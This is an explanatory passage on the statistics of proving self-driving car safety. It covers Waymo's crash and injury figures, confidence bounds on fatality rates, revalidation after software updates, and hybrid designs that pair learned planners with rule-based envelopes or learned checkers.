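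Zero deaths in 200 million miles would show only that a fleet's death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is not enough to show that the fleet is as safe as the average American driver. The US rate was 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first half.

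Waymo's city totals add up to 271 million miles through June 2026. Its summary table combines deaths with serious injuries, so the table below covers three possible death counts.

| Deaths in the record | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles, after 271 million | Miles needed to get below the 2025 US rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |

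The national average includes rural roads, motorcycles and old cars. A fair benchmark for new cars on city streets would probably be lower, and Waymo would need more miles to show that it beats it.

Demonstrating the thousandfold improvement that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for is still far off. Their target allows one death in 30 billion miles, and showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets it would take 90 billion miles without a death. Waymo's fleet had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo 2026), about 50 million of them in the preceding three months. At that pace, 90 billion miles would take about 450 years.

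Mileage is enough to settle the question for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies a benchmark of about 58 crashes, of which the cars had about three. Even if three was lucky, the true average for that distance is unlikely to be above eight, which would still be about 87% below the benchmark. The cars also had about 78 crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 435, and that difference is far too large to be chance. The benchmark could be wrong, but it would have to be several times too high to explain these results.

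Restarting the mileage count after a software update is also less of a problem for serious crashes. Suppose testers counted only the 50 million miles driven in the three months since a major update. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. If the cars had one, the testers could conclude that the new version has at least 56% fewer than human drivers. The same miles would give almost no information about deaths. Hawke and colleagues expect developers to argue from evidence accumulated across versions, as medical researchers sometimes do, but they consider it an open question how to revalidate a changed driving system quickly.

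The serious-injury rate is not a reliable guide to the death rate. The two usually fall together, but a flaw that causes only rare, very violent crashes would hardly affect the injury figures. Analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's data comes from pre-mapped urban roads, so it provides little evidence about safety at freeway speeds (Quartz, 2026).

Tesla's system has driven far more miles than Waymo's. In June, Elluswamy claimed that over more than 10 billion miles, cars using Full Self-Driving were twice as safe as those driven manually with active safety features. Human supervisors chose when to switch the network on and could correct it during nearly all of those miles, so the figure doesn't measure the network alone. Waymo's record doesn't measure its planner alone either, because the planner always drives with a separate checker.

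### Between a full rulebook and none

Few developers hold either extreme position. Guan and colleagues note that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured descriptions of the scene and even safety filters. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve probably differ less than they want to admit, partly because investors like radically new approaches.

One compromise is a thin envelope that enforces physical limits, such as stopping distance and tyre grip, and leaves traffic law and manners to the network. Wayve researchers accepted something close to this in 2021, when Hawke and colleagues wrote that interpretable methods can provide redundant safety against specific failures, and that a simpler system should take over and stop the car when the learned driver is uncertain. Kendall now sounds more sceptical. He told Sequoia Capital that hybrids of rules and learning often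 "get the worst of both worlds", but also that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Comma's design may be a better guide than its founder's remark about cones. A reader's comment under Understanding AI's article describes a separate safety processor that checks the learned system's commands before they reach the car.

The thin envelope is the easiest kind to verify, and it would have let the car past the lorry. It would also have let Waymo's cars into closed construction zones and past stopped school buses, failures that regulators have recently acted on.

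Rules can also be used only during training, to shape the network. In answer to a question at his February talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla penalises collisions in simulation, and that the penalty can come from another model or from explicit collision checks. Guan and colleagues describe planners that learn from rule-based experts. The finished network can still break such a rule when the situation calls for it, which is useful in the puddle example. But a penalty only makes violations rarer, and finding out how rare requires testing, so the lemma applies again.

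A learned checker, such as the one Waymo describes, can in principle recognise the officer and permit the crossing. Nobody can prove that it will always be right, but it needs far less testing than the whole car because engineers can show it dangerous plans. If it rejects all of 3,000 such plans, its miss rate is below one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the planner proposes a dangerous plan once in 100,000 hours, the car would then follow a dangerous plan less than once in 100 million hours. This holds only if the checker's misses are independent of the planner's errors, which is doubtful when a company trains both from the same foundation model. The 3,000 plans must also resemble the mistakes that the current planner makes, so engineers may need a new set each time they retrain the planner.
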